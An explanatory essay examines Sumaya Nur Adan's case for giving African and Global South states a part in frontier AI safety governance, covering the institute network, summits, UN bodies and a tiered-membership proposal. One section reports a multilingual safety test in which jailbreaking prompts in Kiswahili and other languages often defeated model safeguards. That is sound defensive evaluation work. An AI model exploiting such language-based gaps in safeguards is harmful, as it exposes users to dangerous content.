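# Sumaya Nur Adan's case for including Africa and the Global South in frontier AI safety

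## Who is Sumaya Nur Adan, and who takes part in frontier AI safety governance?

Sumaya Nur Adan is a researcher in AI governance, which covers how states, companies and international bodies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. She argues that African countries and the rest of the Global South should help govern the most advanced AI systems, nearly all of which come from companies in the United States and China. "Global South" means the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, which generally have less wealth and less influence over international rules. Adan and her co-authors often write "Global Majority" or "Global AI Majority" for roughly the same countries, though "Global AI Majority" also includes parts of Eastern Europe.

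Adan has a law degree from Strathmore University in Nairobi and a master's in the ethics of AI from Cambridge. Before her master's, she worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, and with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for which she argued at the United Nations for rules on autonomous weapons. The University of Cambridge's profile *Sumaya Adan* also lists facial recognition, liability for AI and China's digital relations with Africa among her early subjects. Her later work is more about institutions. As a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, she studied international models of benefit-sharing, which means deliberately distributing AI's gains, or access to AI, to countries that would otherwise get little of either. She was a 2024 fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,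 a think tank, according to its profile *Sumaya Nur Adan*. She has also worked on international organisations, risk assessment and the design of institutions at the Central AI Risk Function, part of the UK government's science and technology ministry, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Sumaya Nur Adan*.

She is a research affiliate of that Oxford initiative. When the Foresight Institute announced her talk *Decentralized Safety Infrastructure for AI*, it introduced her as an Oxford doctoral candidate who leads the initiative's research on the Global AI Majority. The talk compared security practices at data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. She has co-written almost all her published work. In Joanna Wiaterek's list of *publications*, Adan comes first on a benefit-sharing framework from December 2025 and last of three on a Brookings Institution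 piece from September 2025.

Wiaterek, a frequent co-author, also co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Joanna Wiaterek*. The centre, housed at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, works on the tension between equitable access to AI and the security measures that restrict it. This is very close to Adan's own subject, but neither her Oxford profile nor the Foresight biography lists a post for her there.

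### What there is to govern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems that qualify can change from year to year, but their builders have stayed fairly constant. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves 10% for the rest of the world.

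An evaluation tests what such a system can do and how it behaves, especially where it could cause harm. For example, a government might want to know whether a model could help an amateur break into a computer network. The evaluators define exactly what they want to learn, then choose or build tasks that test it. They run the model on the tasks and keep adjusting their prompts and tools to get its best performance. This step, called capability elicitation, matters because a badly prompted model looks weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. The evaluators then score the results and keep logs so that another team can check the work or compare a different model on the same terms.

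An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Some don't have "safety" in their names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. The shortage therefore extends beyond Africa and the Global South, though rich countries can more easily hire the experts they need.

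Adan wants more states to be able to take part in the international network of AI safety institutes, the AI summits, and the scientific assessments that inform governments about AI's risks.

### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) grew out of a statement of intent that governments issued at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November. In its mission statement, the Network named ten founding members (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024): Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member. No Latin American country belonged, nor did India or China.

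The mission statement refers to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so a state did not need a body called an institute to belong. The members set themselves four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, common practices for testing (with joint exercises where appropriate), shared ways of interpreting the results, and inclusion. For inclusion, they undertook to share information and technical tools, "where appropriate", with countries "at all levels of development", so that a wider range of people could take part in the science.

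A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed their emphasis and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The US, which had hosted the meeting, remained a member. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes the American centre, said the centre would continue to advocate for both rigorous measurement and "U.S. interests" in the Network.

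The Network still had the same ten members, including Kenya, in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute AISI's account of a Network meeting in Seoul that month. The members had just finished their first joint guidance document, which explains how outside evaluators should set objectives, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's capabilities and keep results comparable. Three institutes published shorter pieces alongside it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for sensitive material such as data on chemical or biological weapons. France's discussed what evaluators should prioritize when money and time are short. The next round of guidance will focus on AI agents, which plan and act with little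 supervision.

The Network's remit in 2026 is technical, covering how to test AI and how to make different countries' tests comparable. AISI says evaluation has to spread as AI spreads, but neither the December announcement nor the July account lists inclusion, one of the four founding priorities, as a separate line of work. Adan's best-known proposal would widen the Network through tiered membership, with core, associate and observer members. Some other African writers want a safety institute for Africa.

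### The summits

Ministers, heads of government and company executives attend the summits. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 28.

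In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, examined which countries had endorsed seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the United Nations. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them, which is the figure that writers on this subject cite most. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul.

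| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern European | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| African | 48 | 54 |

Only six African states had joined even one of the seven initiatives. The count dates from September 2024 and excludes regional agreements and UN instruments, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Countries also get no credit for belonging to the African Union or the European Union. The seven countries that were party to every initiative are the members of the G7, and no other country could have been, because the sample included a G7 statement. None of this makes the African figure much less striking, because endorsing any one of the seven would have been enough to take a country off the list of those that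 had joined none. The count doesn't measure influence, since a state may sign a declaration without having helped to shape it.

The Delhi summit was the first of the series in the Global South, and ministers and officials from dozens of countries attended, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), a record of one of its sessions. Speakers there worried about AI concentrating power and wealth in a few nations. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argued in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that earlier high-level meetings had pushed many developing countries' priorities to the margins, and that Delhi showed how to put them at the centre. The subject had also widened, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi, whose theme was "people, planet, and progress". A bigger African presence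 at a summit with this broader subject is not quite the same as a bigger part in frontier AI safety.

### The scientific assessments

Two bodies now review the science for governments. The older effort, the International AI Safety Report, began at the Bletchley summit and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominees on the panel that advises the writers. These include Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African states that signed at Bletchley.

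The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by resolution in August 2025. The advisory body had recommended a similar panel in 2024, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one of its models. Eight of the Panel's 40 members come from African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is a much larger African share than in the Network or on the Bletchley list, though Africa has more than a quarter of the UN's member states and only a fifth of the Panel's seats. The United States and China have two members each. Bengio co-chairs this body too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

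The members serve in a personal capacity, so the eight African scientists do not represent African governments. The Panel's job is to produce annual reports and shorter briefs that set out what the evidence supports and where experts disagree, but it has no power to prescribe policy. It presented a preliminary report in July 2026.

When the Secretary-General's list of 40 Panel members came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing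 countries at the UN, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's call for a fair part in shaping AI governance. The members' terms run until February 2029.

### The Global Dialogue

The United States also objected to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same 2025 resolution set up alongside the Panel. The Dialogue is the main change since the advisory body's count, and any UN member state can attend. In its description of the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the United Nations says that for the first time "every country has a seat at the table".

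Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page for the 2027 session. Total attendance is less certain. The Dialogue's co-chairs reported more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns give a figure of more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. By either count of countries, far more took part than the 75 that had endorsed at least one of the seven initiatives in 2024, although attending a two-day meeting is a smaller commitment for a government than endorsing a text.

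Governments use the Dialogue to compare approaches. It does not replace the G7, the G20 or the OECD, and it has no control over who joins the Network. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports the co-chairs' conclusion that agreement was emerging on four points: that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access, that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop and govern AI, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

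Frontier safety got less attention. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was among the proposed themes, but the three scholars writing in EJIL: Talk! found very little in the national statements about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security. Delegations also divided over human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked but the statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention. Universal access to AI technology, together with the capacity to govern the terms of that access, came up repeatedly, and the scholars thought it was the theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

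## Why does she say African and other Global South states should take part?

Adan's reasons come mainly from two short pieces. She was lead author of *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), which appeared just before the Network's first meeting. Ten months later, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), written for the Brookings Institution, made a more economic case. Both follow a longer white paper, *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), which has twelve authors, with Adan listed first. It argued that a few countries control the development and governance of AI while the Global AI Majority is largely left out.

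Some of Adan's reasons support giving African and other Global South states a role in frontier AI safety, while others support only protecting their people. A government doesn't always have to take part for its people to be protected. Kenyan drivers, for example, benefit from crash tests that European laboratories run without Kenya's help, as long as the roads in the tests are enough like Kenya's.

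### Poorer states absorb shocks less well

Wiaterek and colleagues expect AI's risks to fall hardest on the states with the fewest resources to absorb them. To show how large the losses already are, they write that cybercrime cost African nations "10% of their gross domestic product (GDP), or $4.12 billion" in 2021.

A figure of $4.12 billion can't also be a tenth of Africa's GDP, because the continent would then produce only about $41 billion a year, less than a third of what Kenya produces alone. CIO Africa's *Africa's Digital Growth Outpacing Cybersecurity*, an article about a recent report from the Kenyan security firm Serianu, puts the continent's GDP at $2.8 trillion. By that figure, $4.12 billion is about 0.15% of GDP, and a tenth would be $280 billion.

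INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report* (2021) gives the two numbers together, credits them to Serianu and cites a news story, SciDev.Net's *Rights group launches tool to stem cybercrime in Africa* (2021). That story is about a website for reporting digital rights violations. Its one sentence on Serianu puts the cost at $4.12 billion a year and doesn't give a share of GDP. The story came out in May 2021, so the $4.12 billion cannot be a count of that year's losses. The magazine International Finance attributes the 10% to the UN Economic Commission for Africa instead, and adds that many economists are sceptical.

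The dollar figure is also doubtful. Group-IB, a security company that contributed to INTERPOL's 2025 assessment, reports its estimate as $3 billion for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. INTERPOL (2026) puts the latest losses at $484 million, up from $192 million in 2024. Victims don't report all their losses, so the real cost may be much higher, but all of these sums are far below a tenth of GDP.

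The article's other figure is better supported, and the article reports it fairly, though it is a rough estimate. In April 2022, criminals attacked Costa Rica's government with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack hit more than 20 agencies, and the government declared a national emergency. Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost at around 2.4% of annual GDP, as did Vergara Cobos (2024), in *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book. Her note bases this on a loss of about $30 million a day for 56 days, or $1.6 billion in total. The calculation treats every day as equally costly and ignores business that firms caught up on afterwards. Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, got 2.3% from the same daily loss. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law relayed a press estimate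 of $38 million a day, which over 56 days would come to about 3% of GDP.

Neither figure measures harm from AI. The suspects in Costa Rica were two ransomware gangs, Conti and Hive, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The attacks came months before ChatGPT was released. The link between cybercrime and AI has grown much stronger since. In its 2026 assessment, which draws on a survey of 36 African countries, INTERPOL found that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrime on the continent. Its examples are mostly scams, deepfakes and invented identities good enough to open a bank account or take out a mobile loan.

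Without the 10% figure, the exposure argument no longer shows that cybercrime is already draining the whole continent. There is still some support for its claim that one bad attack can seriously damage a small or poor state. Vergara Cobos cites estimates that the average publicly disclosed incident does more economic harm in developing countries than in rich ones. She also reports that governments in Canada and the United States spend over $30 per person on cybersecurity, compared with less than $1 in India and Mexico. 90% of African countries told INTERPOL (2025) that their capacity for law enforcement or prosecution needed significant improvement.

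All of this is a reason for governments to protect themselves. A government that fears a cyberattack like Costa Rica's needs backups, an emergency response team and police who can investigate, and it can have all of these without joining a network that tests frontier models.

### No country is immune

The 2024 commentary is based more on dangers that all countries share. Adan, Guest and Araujo name autonomous cyberattacks and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and say global coordination would help against both.

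Coordination would help, though much of the benefit doesn't depend on who is coordinating. If the British institute finds that a new model can help someone make a pathogen, and the company fixes the problem before release, people in Nairobi are as safe as people in London. African participation matters more once a dangerous system is in circulation, because then an attack can start anywhere. INTERPOL's 2026 assessment describes fraudsters based in Africa who use AI-written emails against companies in Europe and North America, through infrastructure spread over several jurisdictions. Four operations that INTERPOL coordinated led to more than 1,500 arrests and recovered over $100 million. These results are decent evidence for cooperation that includes African states, but only for cooperation between police forces.

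Adan and her co-authors don't take the argument very far. They warn that it might be wasteful for every country to set up an institute in order to join, and suggest that regional institutes could each represent many countries. Shared danger is a good reason to include every region, but a weaker reason to give each of Africa's 54 countries its own seat.

### Hazards that a narrow group overlooks

According to the same commentary, a wider range of viewpoints could help identify safety problems that people with "a narrower vantage point" would miss. This is the case in which the test road is not like the Kenyan road. If the commentary is right, leaving Africans out makes the tests worse, possibly for everyone.

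Ireri, Abungu and colleagues have since developed the idea at length in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Two of the paper's nine authors, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo, had also worked with Adan on the 2024 white paper, so it is not quite independent of her work.

Their argument is that evaluators imagine a route by which a model could cause harm and then design a test for it, so they are unlikely to test a route they haven't imagined. Ireri and colleagues divide each route into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (where the two meet). Their historical example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The hazard was the same everywhere and the methods were much the same, but the campaign succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where weak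 health systems still had to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication.

Something similar could happen with AI in clinics. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against a World Health Organization threshold of 4.45. Where staff are scarce and the connection drops, there may be no clinician to check the model's advice and no one to step in when an AI agent goes wrong, though an evaluator in a rich country may assume there will be. Ireri and colleagues also describe how AI could cause harm through people who never use a chatbot. Someone uses AI to write incitement against an ethnic group, and it spreads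 by radio, text message and word of mouth to people who can't check it.

Ireri and colleagues also want to change what counts as a severe harm. Anthropic and OpenAI set the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of annual output in the United Kingdom and about 150% in Kenya, so a disaster could ruin Kenya long before it reached the companies' threshold. Ireri and colleagues instead propose 5% of a country's GDP, alongside the death or grave injury of thousands of people. That would be around $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. The Costa Rican attack, at 2.4% of GDP, would reach about half the proposed threshold.

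What they offer is a framework, with no case of a frontier model that passed the usual tests and then caused severe harm in Africa. Their own criteria are hard to meet, too. The harm must be sudden, and it must be harm that would not have happened without frontier AI. Poor medical advice that kills a few people a month across a thousand clinics would probably not qualify, although it is the danger that their figures on electricity and staffing make most plausible. (Whether such harms should count as AI safety at all is a separate dispute.)

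They also find no specifically African form of misalignment, which is when a model fails to do what people intend, since a model learns to exploit a badly chosen goal in the same way in every country. African languages and conditions may instead expose faults that exist everywhere but that testers elsewhere haven't triggered. This supports Adan's case by giving the existing members a self-interested reason to want African testers.

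### What the Network found when it tested in Kiswahili

The Network has already tried something like this. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Kenya and every other member except the United States took part. Kiswahili was one of the ten languages tested, along with Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

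Singapore's institute led the work. The teams produced more than 6,000 new translations of English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and native speakers checked them. The teams then gave the prompts to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, then human annotators graded them again, and the human grades were final. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm.

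| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, average over the languages | 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other |
| Other languages compared with English | Slightly worse in general, but within about 10–15% |
| Jailbreaking prompts in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean | About 50% acceptable for at least one model |
| Gap between the two models in Kiswahili | Up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm |

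Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. In Kiswahili, as in several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. They produced invented or meaningless text more often in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu than in languages with more training data.

So a model that looks reasonably safe in English can be much less safe in Kiswahili, and a buyer in Nairobi might get a much worse result from one model than from the other. Testing only in English would have missed this. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from a single run per language, with few annotators and two models that were not at the frontier even in 2025. The prompts also covered harms such as piracy and money laundering, which are far less severe than the deaths of thousands of people.

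It is also less clear that Kenya had to belong to the Network for these faults to be found. The exercise covered Farsi and Telugu although neither Iran nor India was a member, and Canada's institute supplied the analysis of Cantonese. The grading model's verdicts differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of the Kiswahili ones. In this exercise, automated grading alone would therefore have given much the same results for Kiswahili.

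Besides grading, the annotators found prompts that made no sense where they lived. The Canadian team, for example, pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* couldn't test respect for copyright in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright has expired. A translator or an automated grader could easily miss that. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. For Kiswahili, this takes people who know Kenyan or Tanzanian law and life, though these could be hired researchers just as well as a government delegation.

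A seat may help produce such people. Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie contributed to the multilingual exercise and also co-authored the paper by Ireri and colleagues. Kenya later joined the Network's next exercise, on AI agents. The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, which are much closer to what African police forces are reporting.

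### Legitimacy, common standards and resources

Adan, Guest and Araujo give three more institutional reasons for a larger Network. Members could agree on consistent safety standards, so that countries don't end up with conflicting rules. New members could bring money, staff and facilities. And the Network would have a better claim to speak for the world.

The commentary names China and the United Arab Emirates as the important absentees from standard-setting, because both develop AI close to the frontier, so its argument about standards isn't mainly about Africa. Most African governments will be regulating systems that someone else built. Common testing methods would help them, since a small regulator could then use a bigger one's results, but a country can adopt a published method without helping to write it.

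Resources are the weakest of the three for poorer states. Adan and her co-authors accept that new members may have less technical expertise on average, and they propose joint funding for working groups whose members lack resources. Many of the African members would probably receive this money for some years, which is one of the costs of a larger membership. But they could contribute people, including the speakers and local experts that the multilingual exercise needed.

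Legitimacy is a separate reason to take part, because foreign governments can protect people well without giving them a say in the rules. The complaint about exclusion has plenty of substance, given how few African states had joined any of the initiatives the UN advisory body counted. Wiaterek and colleagues describe the problem in terms of power, saying that a narrow group in exclusive forums may settle the rules around its own interests and put the Global Majority's priorities second.

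Broad consent matters more for a treaty that binds everyone than for a technical group that compares ways of measuring models, and the Network has been moving towards the second role since December 2025. Still, its members decide which harms to measure and in which languages. Adan, Guest and Araujo expected agreement within the Network to feed into formal standards later, in which case the choice of tests would partly determine the rules.

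### Trust, adoption and investment

The Brookings article is mostly about development. It argues against the belief that safety is a luxury for poorer countries that are trying to catch up. Wiaterek and colleagues say that safety work builds the trust people need to adopt technology and provides the predictable rules that investors like. They cite one success and one failure as evidence.

The success is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send and store money by mobile phone. The article credits its "institutional backing and robust security" with reassuring users and so making wide adoption possible. That is plausible, since few people would trust their wages to a system they thought insecure. But the article doesn't compare M-PESA with a less secure rival, and another obvious explanation is the shortage of ordinary banking. In a foreword to INTERPOL's 2021 report, Tarek Sharif,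 the head of the African Union's police body AFRIPOL, attributed the rise of mobile banking in Africa to that shortage and said that new scams had come with it. Five years later INTERPOL called East Africa a hub of mobile money fraud. People there evidently keep using mobile money despite the fraud because it is useful, so security may have been necessary for M-PESA's success without causing it.

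The authors weaken the analogy further when they apply it to AI. They say public trust in AI is already high across the Global Majority because people can see its benefits. If so, distrust isn't holding back adoption. The reason to do safety work would then be to deserve that trust, or to keep it after the first serious accident. That is a good argument, but M-PESA doesn't illustrate it.

The failure is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power. Wiaterek and colleagues use it to show what happens when a country imports technology without attention to local risks, such as environmental hazards or a shortage of engineers. But the plant had no accident, because it never ran. The government shelved it in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster and of the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, whose government had built it, so politics and fear after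 a foreign accident may also have caused the failure. To the extent that safety objections did stop the plant, they did so after the money had been spent. Bataan is therefore a reason to examine local risks before buying, but it doesn't show that safety measures speed up adoption. Someone who sees safety as an obstacle could cite the same plant.

The development argument has better evidence behind it than either story. Vergara Cobos and colleagues compared industries across countries and found that, for a given exposure to cyberattacks, industries performed better where governments had made stronger commitments to cybersecurity. They treat this as a causal effect, based on a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the commitments from other differences between countries. They also found that, among poorer countries, those with more cyber incidents tend to have lower GDP per person,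 but they call this a correlation, not proof. The commitments they measured include cooperation with other countries, but most are domestic measures, such as passing a cybercrime law, setting up a response team or running a public awareness campaign.

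## How would she give them a part without weakening the safety work?

Adan accepts that enlarging the Network could make it worse. In their 2024 commentary, Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that new members might have less expertise and weaker cybersecurity, which could hold back work on the newest systems. A larger group also has more trouble agreeing on priorities, and may settle for the little that every member can accept. And it could be wasteful for every state to found an institute just to join.

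Weak cybersecurity is probably the most serious of these problems. An institute may hold techniques for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that criminals could use these techniques if they leaked, and that a leak becomes more likely as more people hold them. Sharing them with even a completely trustworthy government can therefore add to the risk.

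### Three levels of membership

Adan, Guest and Araujo propose tiered membership, which bodies such as the World Trade Organization already use. Each tier would have its own entry criteria, rights and duties.

| | Core member | Associate member | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Countries with an established safety institute or equivalent | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Other countries, international bodies, universities, companies |
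| Vote | Yes | No, but can follow decisions | No |
| Lead working groups | Yes | No | No |
| See | Everything the Network shares | Selected material | Selected material |
| Duties | Join all activities, lead groups, help run the Network | Contribute to groups, share relevant information | Give expert advice on particular projects |

Suppose the members are deciding which harms their next joint test will cover. A core member can vote on the choice and lead the group that designs the test. A state with an early-stage safety programme would be an associate, so it could join the group and argue for testing mobile money fraud, but not vote. A state with no programme would be an observer, and might advise on a test in one of its languages if the members wanted its help.

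Kenya is harder to place. It is already a full member, and the Network doesn't require its members to have an institute. But Adan, Guest and Araujo identify core members by a "well-resourced" institute or equivalent, and they expect core members to have strong cybersecurity. They don't assign Kenya a tier. If the other members applied these criteria strictly, the reform could demote Kenya, the only African member, even though it is meant to bring more countries in. Kenya would then lose its equal standing, though not a formal vote, because the Network had no formal procedure for making decisions when the three wrote.

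Even core membership, with its access to "all shared resources", would not include testing models before release. Some companies let the British and American institutes do this, but Adan and her co-authors advise against extending it to the whole Network for now. They argue that the information is too sensitive and that companies may prefer to deal with one government at a time. The Network also has no way to make companies comply.

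Thurnherr sorts the information that the British and American institutes hold into three groups:

- **Safe to share by default:** lessons on setting up an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
- **Decide case by case:** early research, risk forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, and test results for models already on the market.
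- **Keep out of the Network by default:** test results from before release, access to unreleased models, model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), and reports of cyberattacks on frontier companies.

Most of what a new institute needs to get started is safe to share. The Network could give that material to associates and observers at little risk, and keep material that needs case-by-case decisions for core members with good security. Adan, Guest and Araujo would restrict some work further. They suggest that methods for evaluating national security risks may be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. Four of the Network's members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Kenya does not. Restricting these methods would make it safer to admit Kenya as a core member, but it would also make core membership less valuable.

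### Who would run the Network, and who would pay

In 2024 the British and American institutes did most of the Network's administration, with help from other parts of their governments. Adan, Guest and Araujo wanted a small secretariat to take over. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would have permanent places, and one to three more places would rotate among the other core members. If all ten founding members were core, Kenya would hold a place between an eighth and three eighths of the time. Associate members would not be eligible for a place. They expected more of the places to rotate as more countries built strong institutes.

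Much of the work would happen in working groups. Standing groups would handle ongoing subjects, such as monitoring AI incidents. Project groups would each produce one thing, such as a new evaluation, and then dissolve. Adan and her co-authors think project groups are especially suitable for newcomers, because bad cooperation would end with the project and good cooperation would give members a reason to invite the newcomer again.

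Members would contribute money voluntarily at first. Later they might pay according to a formula that includes GDP, as members of some international organisations do. If the formula used only GDP, the UK would pay more than 20 times as much as Kenya. The money would support the secretariat and the working groups, including participation by members that couldn't otherwise afford it. Companies and charities could also sponsor projects if the Network had much stronger transparency rules.

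A regional institute could represent many countries at once. The European Union already does something like this in the Network. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, while France also has its own seat. But the commentary does not specify how many votes a regional institute would have. With one vote, an institute for all 54 African countries would have the same voting power as Singapore.

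### Votes would follow capacity

Tiered membership would leave most Global South states without a vote, because a country would need an established institute to vote and most of them don't have one. They would join the Network, but the countries that already do the testing would set its testing priorities. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a wider cycle of dependency and exclusion, in which unequal education, infrastructure and access to decision-making hold these countries back. (Chinasa Okolo also co-wrote both of the white papers that Adan led.) Tiered membership could become part of that cycle, because the states with the least capacity would also have the least say over how the Network helped countries build capacity.

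The commentary proposes combining joint funding, project groups and regional institutes. I think this answers only part of the objection. Joint funding would pay for a country to take part in a group, which is much cheaper than running an institute. Project groups would give its researchers experience, but Adan and her co-authors don't say when that experience would earn a vote. Regional institutes are the most promising idea, since several governments could share the cost of one body that met the core criteria. But someone would still have to pay for it, and the member governments would have to agree on how to use its vote.

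One reasonable defence of the rule is that many new members would lack the staff to examine technical questions and might simply vote with a bigger ally. But choosing which harms to test for depends partly on priorities, and a country doesn't need a laboratory to know what is hurting its people. The Network could keep technical votes for core members and give associates a vote on the list of subjects. That would address much of the objection without weakening security much.

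The Network does not seem to have adopted the plan. Its membership hasn't changed, and the UK now coordinates it, which is closer to an option Adan and her co-authors left for later, in which one institute, perhaps the British one, houses the whole secretariat. The joint tests do look like project groups, and Singapore led the multilingual exercise, so a member other than the UK or the US can run one. But the members had already made joint testing a priority in their founding statement, so the tests are weak evidence that the plan influenced them.

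### From a voice in the rules to access to the technology

*Voice and Access in AI*, the October 2024 white paper, deals with a wider problem than the Network. Adan and colleagues identify several barriers that keep the Global AI Majority out: limited digital infrastructure and computing power, the concentration of AI development in a few hands, training data that is mostly in English, and an uneven distribution of talent. Frontier states also deliberately restrict who can have AI because it is dual-use, meaning that people can use the same system for good or harm.

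The paper assesses a range of options for countries facing these barriers. At one end, building its own model gives a country the most control but requires computing power, data and experts that it lacks because of the barriers. At the other end is structured access, in which people use a finished model through a controlled service while the developer keeps the model itself. A ministry could start using it within weeks, but the developer could later raise the price, change the model or end the ministry's access.

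Adan and her co-authors propose three approaches to the conflict between access and security. As the names suggest, interest alignment means finding arrangements that both frontier states and the excluded countries have reason to want, and participatory architecture means designing institutions in which those countries have a real part. Safety assurance means mechanisms that expand access while meeting security concerns. The tiered Network, which Adan proposed a month later, combines the last two by creating places for new countries and keeping sensitive material from those with weak cybersecurity.

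The near-term recommendations, which include wider internet connectivity, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies, are much less contentious. None of them involves giving out a dangerous model, so governments could start on them before settling the argument over dual-use technology. They are also slow to produce results. A student who begins a degree because of a new education programme won't be evaluating frontier models for several years.

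### Sharing the benefits

Fourteen months later, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and 17 colleagues, 2025) combined access and safety in a single scheme. Its definition requires benefit-sharing to take place "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation, which means stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

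The framework also sets out what Global Majority states should have in place to be ready for these benefits. This is sensible, since a country can't do much with donated computing power without engineers or reliable electricity. But it raises the same difficulty as the Network's voting rule, because the countries that need the most help are the least ready to receive it.

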